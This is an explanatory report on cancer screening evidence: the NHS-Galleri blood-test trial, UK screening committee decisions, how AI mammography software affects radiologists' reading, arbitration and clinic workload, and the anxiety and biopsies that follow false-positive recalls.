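MASAI detected more cancers with no visible increase in false positives, but NHS-Galleri shows why few false positives are not enough to make screening beneficial. The trial tested Galleri, a blood test from the American company GRAIL. Tumours shed DNA into the blood, and the pattern of chemical tags on that DNA differs between cancerous and healthy cells. Machine-learning software classifies the pattern as a cancer signal or no signal and predicts which organ the cancer is growing in, as McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains.

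Earlier detection is appealing because existing screening accounts for fewer than 7% of cancer diagnoses in England, according to *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. No programme covers pancreatic or ovarian cancer, which doctors often find late.

The researchers randomised 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England into two groups. Everyone gave blood at up to three annual visits. The laboratory tested the samples from one group and stored those from the other, and both groups continued with their usual care. People with a positive result went to NHS clinics for investigation. GRAIL paid for the trial and an independent academic group ran it, according to Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Grail multicancer early detection test*.

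*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* gives the results of the blood tests by round.

| Round | People tested | Positive results | Cancers among them | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,325 | 722 | 419 | 303 | 58.0% |
| 2 | 64,498 | 518 | 261 | 257 | 50.4% |
| 3 | 62,323 | 561 | 257 | 304 | 45.8% |
| All rounds | 197,146 tests | 1,801 | 937 | 864 | 52.0% |

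The test wrongly flagged 0.45% of people without cancer, less than a third of the false-positive rate in MASAI. It produced slightly less than one false alarm for each cancer found, whereas breast screening in England produces about three. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail*, Nitzan Rosenfeld, a cancer researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compares the test with urgent NHS referrals for suspected cancer, where only about 6% of patients have the disease.

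PPV fell from 58% to 46% over the three rounds, although the false-positive rate barely changed. The first round picked up cancers that had built up undetected over several years, and later rounds had fewer left to find. A programme that planned its clinics around first-round results would underestimate the share of positive results that were false alarms in later years.

The test missed many more cancers than it found. Over the three rounds, 2,114 negative results were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, so overall sensitivity was 30.7%. Sensitivity was 54.7% for 12 cancers that the researchers had chosen in advance because they can grow quickly and doctors often find them late. These included cancers of the lung, bowel, pancreas and ovary.

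The main question was whether yearly testing would reduce the number of these 12 cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV. The researchers had hoped for a fall of 20%. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, found no fall. The rate was 3% higher in the tested group (rate ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). That interval rules out a fall of much more than 8%, including the hoped-for 20%, at least over the period of the trial.

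Stage IV cancers alone were 14% less common in the tested group (ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.00). This result is of borderline statistical significance, and it was a secondary outcome in a trial that did not meet its primary outcome.

The trialists think the test had a real effect that the main outcome didn't show. They report on the NHS-Galleri trial website that stage IV diagnoses among the 12 cancers were 9% lower in the first round, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third. Stage III diagnoses rose, especially in the first round, which could mean that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. The last row of the stage table above shows how such a shift leaves the combined total unchanged. Charles Swanton, one of the chief investigators, calls the stage IV reduction clinically meaningful because the outlook for many cancers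 is far worse at stage IV than at any earlier stage. Tested people also had 16% more diagnoses at stages I and II, and 20% fewer of their cancers were found in an emergency.

Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, told the Science Media Centre that the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify". He considers the explanation for the extra stage III cancers entirely speculative and notes that several of the confidence intervals are consistent with no effect. He also expects population-wide use to take scans and biopsies away from people with symptoms, while the NHS is missing its targets for diagnosing cancer quickly. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, which Levin-Scherz quotes, the answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no'".

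Rosenfeld's view falls between these. He calls the strengthening trend perhaps the most exciting part of the results, because it suggests that further years of testing might keep reducing late-stage disease. But he also calls a growing benefit an untested possibility, and warns that people who pick out favourable results after the main outcome has failed risk changing the standard for success.

The total number of cancers raises the same puzzle as in MASAI. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers of all types in the tested group and 3,400 in the other. Screening found 1,173 in the tested group and 290 in the other, a difference of 883. The tested group had 646 fewer cancers diagnosed by other routes. This offset about three-quarters of the extra cancers found by screening, as expected when a test brings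 diagnoses forward. The other 237 may be cancers that would have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, cancers that would never have surfaced, or a chance difference between the groups.

Webb and colleagues note that early-stage cancers that shed enough DNA for a blood test to detect may have a worse outlook than other cancers of the same stage. The evidence comes from blood taken after diagnosis, so the pattern may not hold in screening. If it does, some patients whose cancers the test finds at stage II will fare more like patients at stage III, and a stage shift will exaggerate the number of lives saved. This concern does not apply to mammography in the same way.

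The critics have the better case on adoption. The trialists' explanation fits the figures by round and could well be right, but a health service that bought the test now would be relying on a secondary outcome, with no evidence yet on deaths. Further follow-up can settle much of this, and the researchers plan to repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data and to examine cancer deaths in a few years.

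Regulators may approve a test because it detects cancer accurately, leaving screening programmes to find out whether detection helps. In September 2026, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted in favour of approving GRAIL's Galleri test. The panel also wanted GRAIL to remove claims of "early" detection, and the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reports that Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, thinks the data do not support widespread use.

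The low false-positive rate of 0.45% limits the harm a screening programme does, but it doesn't measure the benefit. If the NHS tested ten million people a year, about 45,000 of them would have a false alarm. That might be justified if the programme saved thousands of lives, but it would be hard to justify if thousands of people only learned of incurable cancers a year sooner.

### The UK committee's terms for early evidence

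On 25 May 2026, five days before the trialists presented their full results, the UK National Screening Committee published two position statements in the BMJ, one on surrogate outcomes in cancer screening trials and the other on multi-cancer tests. The committee addresses the first to test developers, researchers and funders, who need to know before they design a trial what evidence it must produce.

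The committee still regards randomised trials that show fewer deaths as the definitive standard, according to LabMedica's *Position Statements Outline Evidence Standards for Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* (2026). A fall in late-stage cancer can inform the committee's judgement of benefits and harms, but for now it cannot replace deaths as the measure, because nobody has a reliable way to validate a surrogate outcome for screening. While data on deaths accumulate, the committee supports phased, reversible introductions of promising tests, with criteria for continuing or withdrawing fixed in advance.

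How cautious a committee should be about using late-stage cancer as a surrogate for death seems to depend on the type of cancer. In *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, Brentnall, Duffy and colleagues (2025) examined 57 trials to see whether those that reduced late-stage cancer also reduced deaths. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was 0.69 across all cancers, but it ranged from 0.91 for lung cancer to 0.58 for bowel cancer, with breast cancer at 0.79. The interval for bowel cancer was 0.27 to 0.93, so the relationship there could be weak or very strong.

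In 56 of 61 comparisons, the estimated effect on deaths fell within the confidence interval for the effect on late-stage cancer. This test is lenient because a small trial's interval can be wide enough to include very different results. Among the 19 comparisons with a clear fall in late-stage cancer, the estimate for deaths fell outside the interval in three. Brentnall and colleagues see potential in the measure but want more research on when to measure late-stage cancer and on cancers that no screening trial has covered, several of which Galleri targets.

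Webb and colleagues point out that survival with advanced prostate cancer has improved markedly in recent years. As treatment for late-stage disease improves, preventing late-stage cancers through screening saves fewer lives, so the relationship between cancers prevented and lives saved in trials from the 1990s may overstate the benefit today.

In its statement on multi-cancer tests, the committee asks researchers to specify how a programme would use the test, because testing everyone over 50 would need different evidence from testing a high-risk group. It also asks them to report results separately for each type of cancer where feasible, LabMedica reports. A combined figure could hide a large benefit for one cancer and pure overdiagnosis for another. The committee also wants evidence on false positives, the burden of diagnostic tests, equity, acceptability and cost. No country has yet put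 a multi-cancer test into an organised screening programme.

### The prostate decision

Prostate screening can do harm even when its results are correct. The usual first test measures a protein in the blood, prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and a raised level can lead to a scan, a biopsy and treatment. Webb and colleagues report that some trials of PSA screening have found fewer deaths from prostate cancer and others have not. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause problems, yet treatment can leave a man incontinent or impotent.

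In March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee decided against screening men in general for prostate cancer, concluding that it was "likely to cause more harm than good". Its *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) name the main harms as incontinence and erectile dysfunction in men who did not need treatment. These men are not counted as false positives, because they had cancer. An algorithm that made PSA screening more specific would spare other men unnecessary scans and biopsies, but it would help these men only if it could also tell harmless cancers from dangerous ones.

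The committee relied on a University of Sheffield model that predicted the effects of screening on different groups of men. The committee recommended a PSA test every two years, from age 45 to 61, for men who carry a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and have a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. These men have a higher risk of dangerous disease, so a larger share of the cancers that screening finds is worth treating. The draft recommendation had also included men with BRCA1 variants, but results from the updated model no longer supported screening them.

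Nearly 1,000 people and organisations responded to a public consultation on the draft. Most members of the public who wrote in wanted screening for all men, and many had prostate cancer or had a relative with it. They felt the committee had overstated the harms and underestimated the benefits, and some described how a PSA test had helped them. These accounts deserve attention, but they cannot settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because men who have surgery and recover can credit the test with saving their lives even if their cancer would never have grown.

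Other respondents objected that the model assumed outdated care, in which men went straight from a PSA test to a biopsy. The committee replied that the model in fact included an MRI scan before any biopsy and drew on the recent experience of men in England. Some respondents also thought that the modellers had assumed overdiagnosis. It was one of the model's predictions, although that prediction still depends on assumptions about how fast untreated cancers grow.

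Respondents also questioned the cost-effectiveness threshold. According to the minutes, screening failed to do more good than harm "using the NICE threshold", the limit on what the NHS will normally pay for a given gain in health. This wording combines a judgement about health with one about cost. Screening could improve men's health slightly overall and still cost too much, and a man deciding whether to have a PSA test would want to know whether the committee meant that screening had no overall health benefit or that the benefit was too small for the cost.

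Another objection concerned Black men, who are more likely than other men to develop prostate cancer. The committee did not recommend screening them as a group because it lacked the data to judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. Critics can fairly reply that men at higher risk should not have to wait longest because data about them is missing. The committee says it will work with the researchers running TRANSFORM, a British trial of prostate screening, to fill the gap as soon as possible. It is also keeping the Sheffield model open so that it can change the recommendation in light of new results.

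## What an algorithm does to a programme's workload

The 44% cut in workload in the MASAI trial covered only screen reading, not the time staff spent examining the women they recalled. Most published workload figures for AI in breast screening are limited in the same way, because readings are easy to count and the software removes them directly. But a false positive that takes a reader less than a minute can take up an hour of clinic time, so a programme could report a large cut in workload even though its staff were busier.

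### Four kinds of work

Reading is the most common task because every mammogram needs it. It is also the quickest. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that readings in Norway took a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. In England the readers include radiologists, other breast doctors and radiographers with extra training.

Arbitration takes longer and needs more people. When two radiologists in Denmark's Capital Region disagree, they discuss the case or bring in a third, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. Kelly and colleagues point out that some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate.

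Assessment is the clinic visit after a recall. Norwegian clinics allow about an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, and other staff work on her case too.

Surveillance is the extra follow-up for women who don't go straight back to routine screening. A December 2025 update to England's *Breast screening clinical guidelines for screening management* (2010) shortened the wait to six months for women who need an early return because of a mass, asymmetry or distortion. Women who have had breast cancer also need follow-up. Vejborg (*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026) notes that the Capital Region offers mammograms to about 8,150 previously treated women in their seventies, although routine screening stops at 69. Each extra cancer that a model finds, including an overdiagnosed one, can add a woman to this kind of follow-up, which workload studies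 rarely count.

### Less reading, more arbitration

Kelly and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Google's model had replaced the second reader in five British services.

| | Two human readers | One human and the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60% |
| Total, measured in single reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32% |

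The totals in the bottom row count each arbitration as five ordinary reads:

249,916 + (5 × 7,740) = 288,616

133,943 + (5 × 12,408) = 195,983

The weight of five comes from earlier British research, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single read took 25.

The model removed 115,973 reads, one for each woman whose images it could process. Almost 9,000 other women still needed two human readers, for example because they had breast implants or extra X-ray views. The model also added 4,668 arbitrations, which took as much time as 23,340 reads, so the net saving was 92,633 reads.

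Dividing the net saving by five shows that 18,527 more arbitrations would have cancelled it. The services would then have had about 30,900 arbitrations, four times as many as with two human readers, covering about a quarter of the women they screened. Arbitration can therefore increase a great deal before it uses up the time saved on reading. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation with 275,900 cases, found that human workload would fall by 30% to 45% even though the arbitration rate would rise from 3.3% to 12.3%.

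The result depends on how long arbitration takes and how many people attend. For planning purposes, Hovda and colleagues assumed one minute for a read and five minutes for a consensus meeting, attended by an average of 2.5 radiologists. Each meeting then takes as much radiologist time as 12.5 reads instead of five, which reduces the saving in Kelly and colleagues' simulation from 32% to 17%. The Norwegian times are deliberately generous, so 17% is a cautious estimate.

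An algorithm may also save time for some staff and add work for others. If radiographers do many of a service's second reads but only radiologists arbitrate, the algorithm frees radiographers and gives radiologists more to do. The UK has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

A model can also increase reading if it serves as an extra check on two human readers, as in the GEMINI study. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reported that this arrangement increased reading by 4% to 6%.

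### What happened when people did the arbitrating

Kelly and colleagues estimated the time that arbitration would take, but nobody arbitrated the cases. In the companion second-reader study, pairs of readers settled 8,732 cases from two of the five services, some with the model as second reader and some without it.

The increase in arbitration depended on each centre's rules for which cases to arbitrate. At one centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, the model raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already arbitrated every case that either reader found suspicious, and its arbitrations rose only from 2,558 to 3,125.

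The study estimates that reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. These percentages divide the net saving by the time two humans spend on first and second reads, without counting the time they already spend on arbitration. Including that time in the baseline, as Kelly and colleagues did, gives savings of 33% and 34%. The two centres therefore saved nearly the same proportion of their workload, and the second centre's published figure is higher because it leaves out a larger amount of existing arbitration.

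The readers had a hard job because 93% of the cases they reviewed showed no cancer. They correctly dismissed 2,307 of the model's false flags, but they also dismissed its flags on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each of those 93 women.

If the arbitrators had accepted all of these flags, they would have sent 2,400 more women to the clinics, in addition to the roughly 1,800 they did recall. Dismissing the flags spared the clinics that work but lost most of the earlier detection that the model had made possible.

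Kelly and colleagues' simulation estimated an 18% rise in cancer detection alongside the 32% saving in time. The detection estimate counted cancers that would have reached arbitration or the clinic, but could not show how many the arbitrators would have dismissed. When real readers arbitrated, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the model and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A service that used this model as a second reader could reasonably expect to save time, but should not count on finding more cancers.

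Better information might help the arbitrators. The software drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not display its scores, so a faint suspicion looked the same as a strong one. In a survey after the study, 12 of the 21 readers who responded said the model was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits, and 12 said it was unreliable when a woman had earlier images. Most said they "somewhat trusted" it. The study suggests showing a confidence value for each box and training the model to use earlier mammograms. Another option is to send the highest-scoring cases straight to the clinic, which would save arbitration time but remove the check on false positives among them.

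People can also trust a model too much. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists agreed too readily with some wrong flags and too rarely with some correct ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. They discussed 5,480 of the 54,991 women and recalled 1,348. If they had been less willing to dismiss a flag, the clinics would quickly have had more recalled women to see.

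### Programmes that use the software

Denmark's Capital Region began using AI in routine screening in November 2021. The software scores each mammogram, one radiologist reads those that look normal, and two read the rest. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared about 60,000 women screened before the change with 58,000 screened after it. Radiologists did 38,977 fewer reads than double reading would have required, a reduction of 33.5%. The recall rate fell by 20.5%, from 3.09% to 2.46%, while the cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

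Cutting reads by a third cuts reading time by less than a third, because the software removes the easiest reads. In the German study described below, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on mammograms that the software had marked as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If Danish readers worked at the same speeds, they saved about 27% of their reading time.

The fall in recalls probably overstates the effect of the software. Vejborg, who heads the programme, reports a recall rate of 2.5% in the screening round before the comparison period, when radiologists had no AI, so the 3.09% baseline was unusually high and the later 2.46% was close to the earlier rate. The median gap between screens also rose from 845 days before the change to 993 after it, giving cancers more time to become visible. Still, the software does not seem to have increased recalls. In a later analysis of 270,974 women,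 Lauritzen reports a 36% reduction in reading, with fewer recalls and a lower proportion of interval cancers.

Vejborg's figures also indicate the effect of dropping the one remaining reader for low-risk mammograms. Up to the end of 2022, radiologists read 53,438 of these, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. Without those readings, the programme would have avoided 201 false-positive recalls but missed the 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the last mammogram, and the software had no earlier images for comparison.

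The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), included 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and a consensus conference with at least one head radiologist discussed any case that either found suspicious. The software marked some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists when they passed a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious.

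After statistical adjustment, the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.3 without it, and the share of cases going to a consensus conference barely changed. There were about 8% more biopsies with AI, though this could be due to chance. The AI's alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, which is fewer than two false-positive recalls for each cancer found and a good use of clinic time.

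The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the mammograms already marked normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in several ways and got similar results each time, but a randomised trial would have needed less adjustment.

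The 57% cut in workload in the PRAIM paper is hypothetical. It assumes that no radiologist reads the mammograms marked normal. Under that assumption, the recall rate would also fall, by 15%, because none of those women would be recalled.

An evaluation in Derby went much worse. Radiologists there ran a commercial model in the background on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024. The model flagged 13.6% of women for recall, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*, while the human readers recalled 3.2% after discussing doubtful cases. The model's rate was still more than twice the readers' usual rate before discussion, 5% to 5.5%, which is the fairer comparison. Radiologists reviewed 1,135 cases that only the model had flagged and recalled one woman, who did not have cancer. The model also missed 8 of the 91 cancers found during the evaluation.

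Shama Puri and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, concluded that without human checks the model would create a clinic workload "unsustainable for U.K. breast screening units", according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*. They also expected human checking to require many more arbitrations. As a second reader, the model would have removed about 9,500 reads and added roughly 1,100 arbitrations. If an arbitration takes as long as five reads, the service would still have saved some time. At the Norwegian planning figure of 12.5 reads per arbitration, it would have lost time without detecting any extra cancers.

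The table applies the change in recall rate from each of these studies to a service that screens 50,000 women a year.

| Study | Who decides on recall | Recall without AI | Recall with AI | Change in clinic appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-reader study, England | Human arbitrators | 4.2% | 3.9% | 150 fewer |
| Lauritzen and colleagues, Denmark | Radiologists | 3.09% | 2.46% | 315 fewer |
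| Eisemann and colleagues, Germany | Radiologists | 3.83% | 3.74% | 45 fewer |
| Vejborg, Danish simulation | Model alone | 2.5% | 5.8% | about 1,600 more |
| AuntMinnieEurope, Derby | Model alone | 3.2% | 13.6% | 5,200 more |

The Danish simulation used an older version of the software, set to find as many cancers as experienced radiologists did. In all three studies where people made the final decision, the number of appointments fell or hardly changed. When the model was used alone, the number at least doubled. A different operating point can avoid this increase. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a model used alone at a sensitive setting recalled 48% more women than the first reader. At a stricter setting, it recalled about as many but missed more cancers.

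### When clinic work cancels the saving

Screen reading is a small part of breast radiologists' work. Norway has 70.7 full-time radiologist positions at its 16 breast centres, and Hovda and colleagues estimate that screen reading takes up 6.5 of them, or 9%. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 positions, or 4.5% of the total. Even the largest centre would gain only about a third of a position. Installing the software, testing it locally and monitoring it would use some of the time saved.

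Assessing recalled women already takes up about 6.2 Norwegian radiologist positions, almost as many as reading does. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessment would need 10.8 positions, an increase of 4.6, which is more than the 3.3 saved.

Dropping one reader saves about a minute for each woman screened, and each recall takes about an hour. One extra recall for every 60 women, a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the recall rate, would therefore cancel the saving. This assumes that arbitration does not increase, so in practice a smaller rise would be enough.

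In the earlier example of a service that screens 50,000 women a year, a rise of one percentage point in the recall rate would mean 500 more women needing an appointment each year, or about ten a week. The next table combines this with the changes in reading and arbitration from Kelly and colleagues' simulation, scaled down to the size of the service. One column uses their timings for reading and arbitration, and the other uses the Norwegian planning times. Both allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each assessment.

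| Change in staff hours per year | Kelly and colleagues' timings | Norwegian planning times |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −322 | −773 |
| Arbitration | +68 | +389 |
| Assessment of 500 more women | +500 | +500 |
| Total | +246 | +116 |

The service ends up with more work under either set of timings. The saving would disappear if the recall rate rose by about half a percentage point in the first column, or about three-quarters of a point in the second. Neither column includes work by nurses, radiographers or pathologists. If the extra women recalled had biopsies as often as women with false-positive recalls in PRAIM, there would be about 60 more biopsies a year.

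Vejborg's estimate is more favourable to AI. She equates one assessment appointment with 30 to 50 single reads, so 500 more appointments would take as long as 15,000 to 25,000 reads. With each arbitration counted as five reads, the model would save a net 37,000 reads, so the service would still save the equivalent of 12,000 to 22,000 reads. But she warns that even a small rise in recall reduces the benefit.

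The rise in recall that would cancel the saving is between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points, depending on whose timings are right. A service can narrow this range by timing its own readers and clinics for a few weeks, which would take few resources. If recall falls instead, the service saves appointment time as well as reading time. The second-reader study suggests there would be 150 fewer appointments, which would save 150 hours.

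### Patients who share the clinic

Women who find a lump or have another symptom also need breast imaging and sometimes a biopsy. NHS England's *Faster diagnostic pathways* specifies that an examination, mammogram, ultrasound and biopsy should be available on the same day for people with suspected cancer. The service should tell them within 28 days whether they have cancer. In Norway, the radiologists who read screening mammograms also see women with symptoms. Even where a hospital runs separate sessions for screening and symptomatic patients, both may depend on the same staff and ultrasound rooms.

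A clinic that is nearly full can't absorb many extra patients. For example, a clinic might have 100 appointments a week and 98 patients who need them, some recalled from screening and some with symptoms. Ten more recalls a week raise demand to 108, so the queue grows by eight patients a week. After a year, 416 people are waiting, which is more than four weeks' work. A new patient who joins the end of the queue will miss the 28-day target before anyone examines her.

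If the clinic gives one group priority, the other waits longer. Protecting the three-week standard for recalled women will delay patients with symptoms, who are generally more likely to have cancer than a woman whom only the model has flagged. If all 416 people in the queue had symptoms, and 6% of them had cancer, as with urgent NHS referrals in general, about 25 people with cancer would be waiting.

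However, a model that found one more cancer per 1,000 women, as in PRAIM, would find 50 more a year in this service. Some of those women would gain months or years, while the 25 in the queue would lose a few weeks. The delay means the service needs more appointments before it switches the model on, but it is not reason enough alone to reject the model.

The evidence that extra recalls would delay patients with symptoms is indirect. Kelly and colleagues could not measure the effect on clinics, which would require a study in which the model's output changed women's care. But there is good evidence that services have little spare capacity. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology and Clinical Oncology Workforce Censuses* (2026), 92% of clinical directors in radiology said staff shortages were causing backlogs and delaying treatment. Many clinical leaders knew of patients whose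 condition had worsened as a direct result. These answers cover all of radiology, not only breast clinics. For breast services, HSJ's *Influx of very low risk referrals sparks review of cancer services* reported that performance against a two-week target for women with breast problems had fallen sharply. AI did not cause that, but many false positives would also fill clinics with people at low risk.

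A shortage of readers is easier to fix with money than a shortage of clinic staff. The UK is short of 2,300 radiology consultants, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, and it spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary doctors. Two-thirds of that went to private companies that read scans. Companies can read mammograms remotely, but a biopsy needs a trained person in the room with the patient. A model that saves reading time but adds clinic work therefore worsens the shortage that is harder to fix.

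Services could move the saved time into the clinics. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes Lauritzen as saying that AI could help to "reprioritize the radiologist's workload". This should be fairly easy in Norway, where the readers are radiologists who already assess recalled women. In England, much of the time saved may be radiographers' time, and they would need the right training and a room before they could take on more assessments. EEPRU's *Theme 4* describes a closely related research project on whether having radiographers do both reads would ease the pressure on staff and how it would affect assessment capacity.

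## What a false positive costs the person who receives it

A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, but the woman recalled spends days or weeks not knowing whether she has cancer, and she may have a biopsy. After the clinic clears her, she may keep worrying, skip her next mammogram or, in some countries, get a bill. How much the recall harms her depends largely on which tests she needs and how long she waits for an answer.

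### From the letter to the all-clear

At the clinic, staff usually start with extra X-ray views, which enlarge the suspicious area or show it from another angle. Often the area turns out to be normal tissue that overlapped in the first image. An ultrasound scan can then show whether a lump is solid or a harmless cyst. If these tests rule out cancer, the woman can go home the same day with an all-clear. Otherwise, she has a needle biopsy and waits for the laboratory result.

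In *Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms*, Tosteson, Fryback and colleagues asked 494 American women from DMIST, a large trial of digital mammography, what had happened in the year after a false positive. The table combines the women's answers with Stockholm records analysed by Mao, He and colleagues (2023) in *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, and with British data from the review *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*.

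| Step | Share of women with a false positive | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Another mammogram | 57% | United States |
| Ultrasound | 29% | United States |
| Appointment with a surgeon | 7% | United States |
| Needle biopsy or aspiration | 15% | United States |
| Needle biopsy | 25% | Stockholm |
| Surgery to remove a lump | 2.3% | United Kingdom |

The American imaging figures are probably too low. A third of the women reported no further imaging, although a radiologist had recommended more tests or a consultation for all of them.

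In the German PRAIM study, about 12% of women with a false-positive recall had a biopsy, half the share in Stockholm. If a service that screens 50,000 women a year recalled 500 extra women, as in the earlier example, between 60 and 125 of them would have a biopsy at these two rates. At the British rate, 11 or 12 would have an operation, though needle techniques have probably made such operations rarer since those data were collected.

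A model could change this mix as well as the total. Many readers in the English second-reader study complained that the model flagged too many calcium deposits. Ultrasound often can't show them, so a radiologist who remains suspicious may have to take a tissue sample. A hundred extra recalls for calcium would therefore harm the women more than a hundred for overlapping tissue, and a programme that counted only recalls would miss the difference.

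A needle biopsy commonly leaves bruising and soreness for a few days, and occasionally causes an infection or heavy bleeding. Some evidence suggests that biopsies can have longer effects. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women 18 months after screening, 30 of whom had had a biopsy. Eight of the 30 had pain in the breast and ten had reduced sexual sensitivity. With so few women, the true rate of pain could be between about 12% and 46%. Biopsies at that time were also more likely to involve surgery, so these figures are a poor guide to the effects of needle biopsy today.

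The radiation risk is small. Ultrasound uses no X-rays, and a few more views of one breast give it roughly the dose it received at screening. A woman in England who attends screening seven times and is recalled once receives about as much radiation as she would from eight screening visits.

How long she waits varies far more. Mao and colleagues found that in Stockholm, half of the recalled women who came for assessment did so within 13 days of the mammogram, and 90% within 27 days. But some women do not get a final answer at the first visit. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* cites research in which services had declared only 64% of women with a false positive free of cancer after six months, and about 90% after a year.

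Most of the longest waits come from short-interval follow-up, in which a woman returns after six months. This is common in the United States and rare in England. She may have to return again six months later, and perhaps again a year after that, according to Winstead's *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results*. Diana Miglioretti, a screening researcher at the University of California, Davis, has been through it herself. She told Winstead that when the all-clear comes, "it can feel like all the anxiety and inconvenience were for nothing".

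### Anxiety during the wait and afterwards

In *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?*, Long, Brooks and colleagues (2019) reviewed seven interview-based studies and found that women attended screening to prove they were healthy. Being recalled therefore came as a shock and left them feeling powerless.

The most detailed measurements come from Denmark. *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) followed 272 women with false positives and 174 with breast cancer, all recalled by the Copenhagen and Funen programmes in 2004–05. It compared them with 864 women who had normal results and had attended the same clinics on the same days. The women filled in the Consequences of Screening in Breast Cancer, a questionnaire written to measure the effects of screening, up to five times over three years.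 It covers 12 outcomes, including anxiety, sleep, low mood and sexuality.

The table shows how much higher the recalled women scored than the women with normal results on an anxiety scale from 0 to 18.

| Time | False positive | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| At the recall clinic, before any tests | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| 1 month after the final diagnosis | 2.39 | 5.35 |
| 6 months | 1.08 | 3.68 |
| 18 months | 0.95 | 2.38 |
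| 36 months | 0.87 | 2.19 |

At the clinic, women with false positives and women with true positives were almost equally anxious while they waited, because nobody yet knew which of them had cancer.

The count of harm should therefore also include the length of the wait. If 500 more women a year each wait two weeks between the letter and the all-clear, the programme adds 1,000 weeks of this anxiety. Suppose the extra recalls also lengthen the clinic's queue by a week. A service with the English recall rate already recalls about 2,000 of its 50,000 women, so all 2,500 now wait a week longer. That delay adds another 2,500 weeks of anxiety, more than the extra recalls add on their own.

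Women who wait longer for the all-clear may not feel worse afterwards. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, divided the same 272 women into four groups by how long they had waited, from no time to more than 120 days. They found no statistically significant differences in how the women felt afterwards. However, the groups were small, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

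Four-fifths of the anxiety gap had gone by six months, but the rest hardly shrank after that. At three years, women with a false positive still scored worse on all 12 outcomes. Brodersen and Siersma conclude that false positives cause long-term harm. The consistent pattern supports them, but the evidence at three years is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Only four of the 12 differences met their own standard of statistical significance, and anxiety was not one of them. The outcomes also overlap, since a woman who sleeps badly is more likely to feel low, so the 12 results are not independent evidence.

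The study also found that, six months after the diagnosis, women with a false positive had changed about as much in inner calm as women with cancer. Women with cancer had changed more in "existential values", by 1.15 points on a 12-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study is often remembered as showing that a false positive changed both as much as cancer did, but the missed significance test is not good evidence that the groups were equal on existential values. The scale also counts change in either direction, so a woman who had come to value her life more scored the same as one who had come to value it less by the same amount. Brodersen and Siersma reply that relief is no benefit when the same screening caused the fear.

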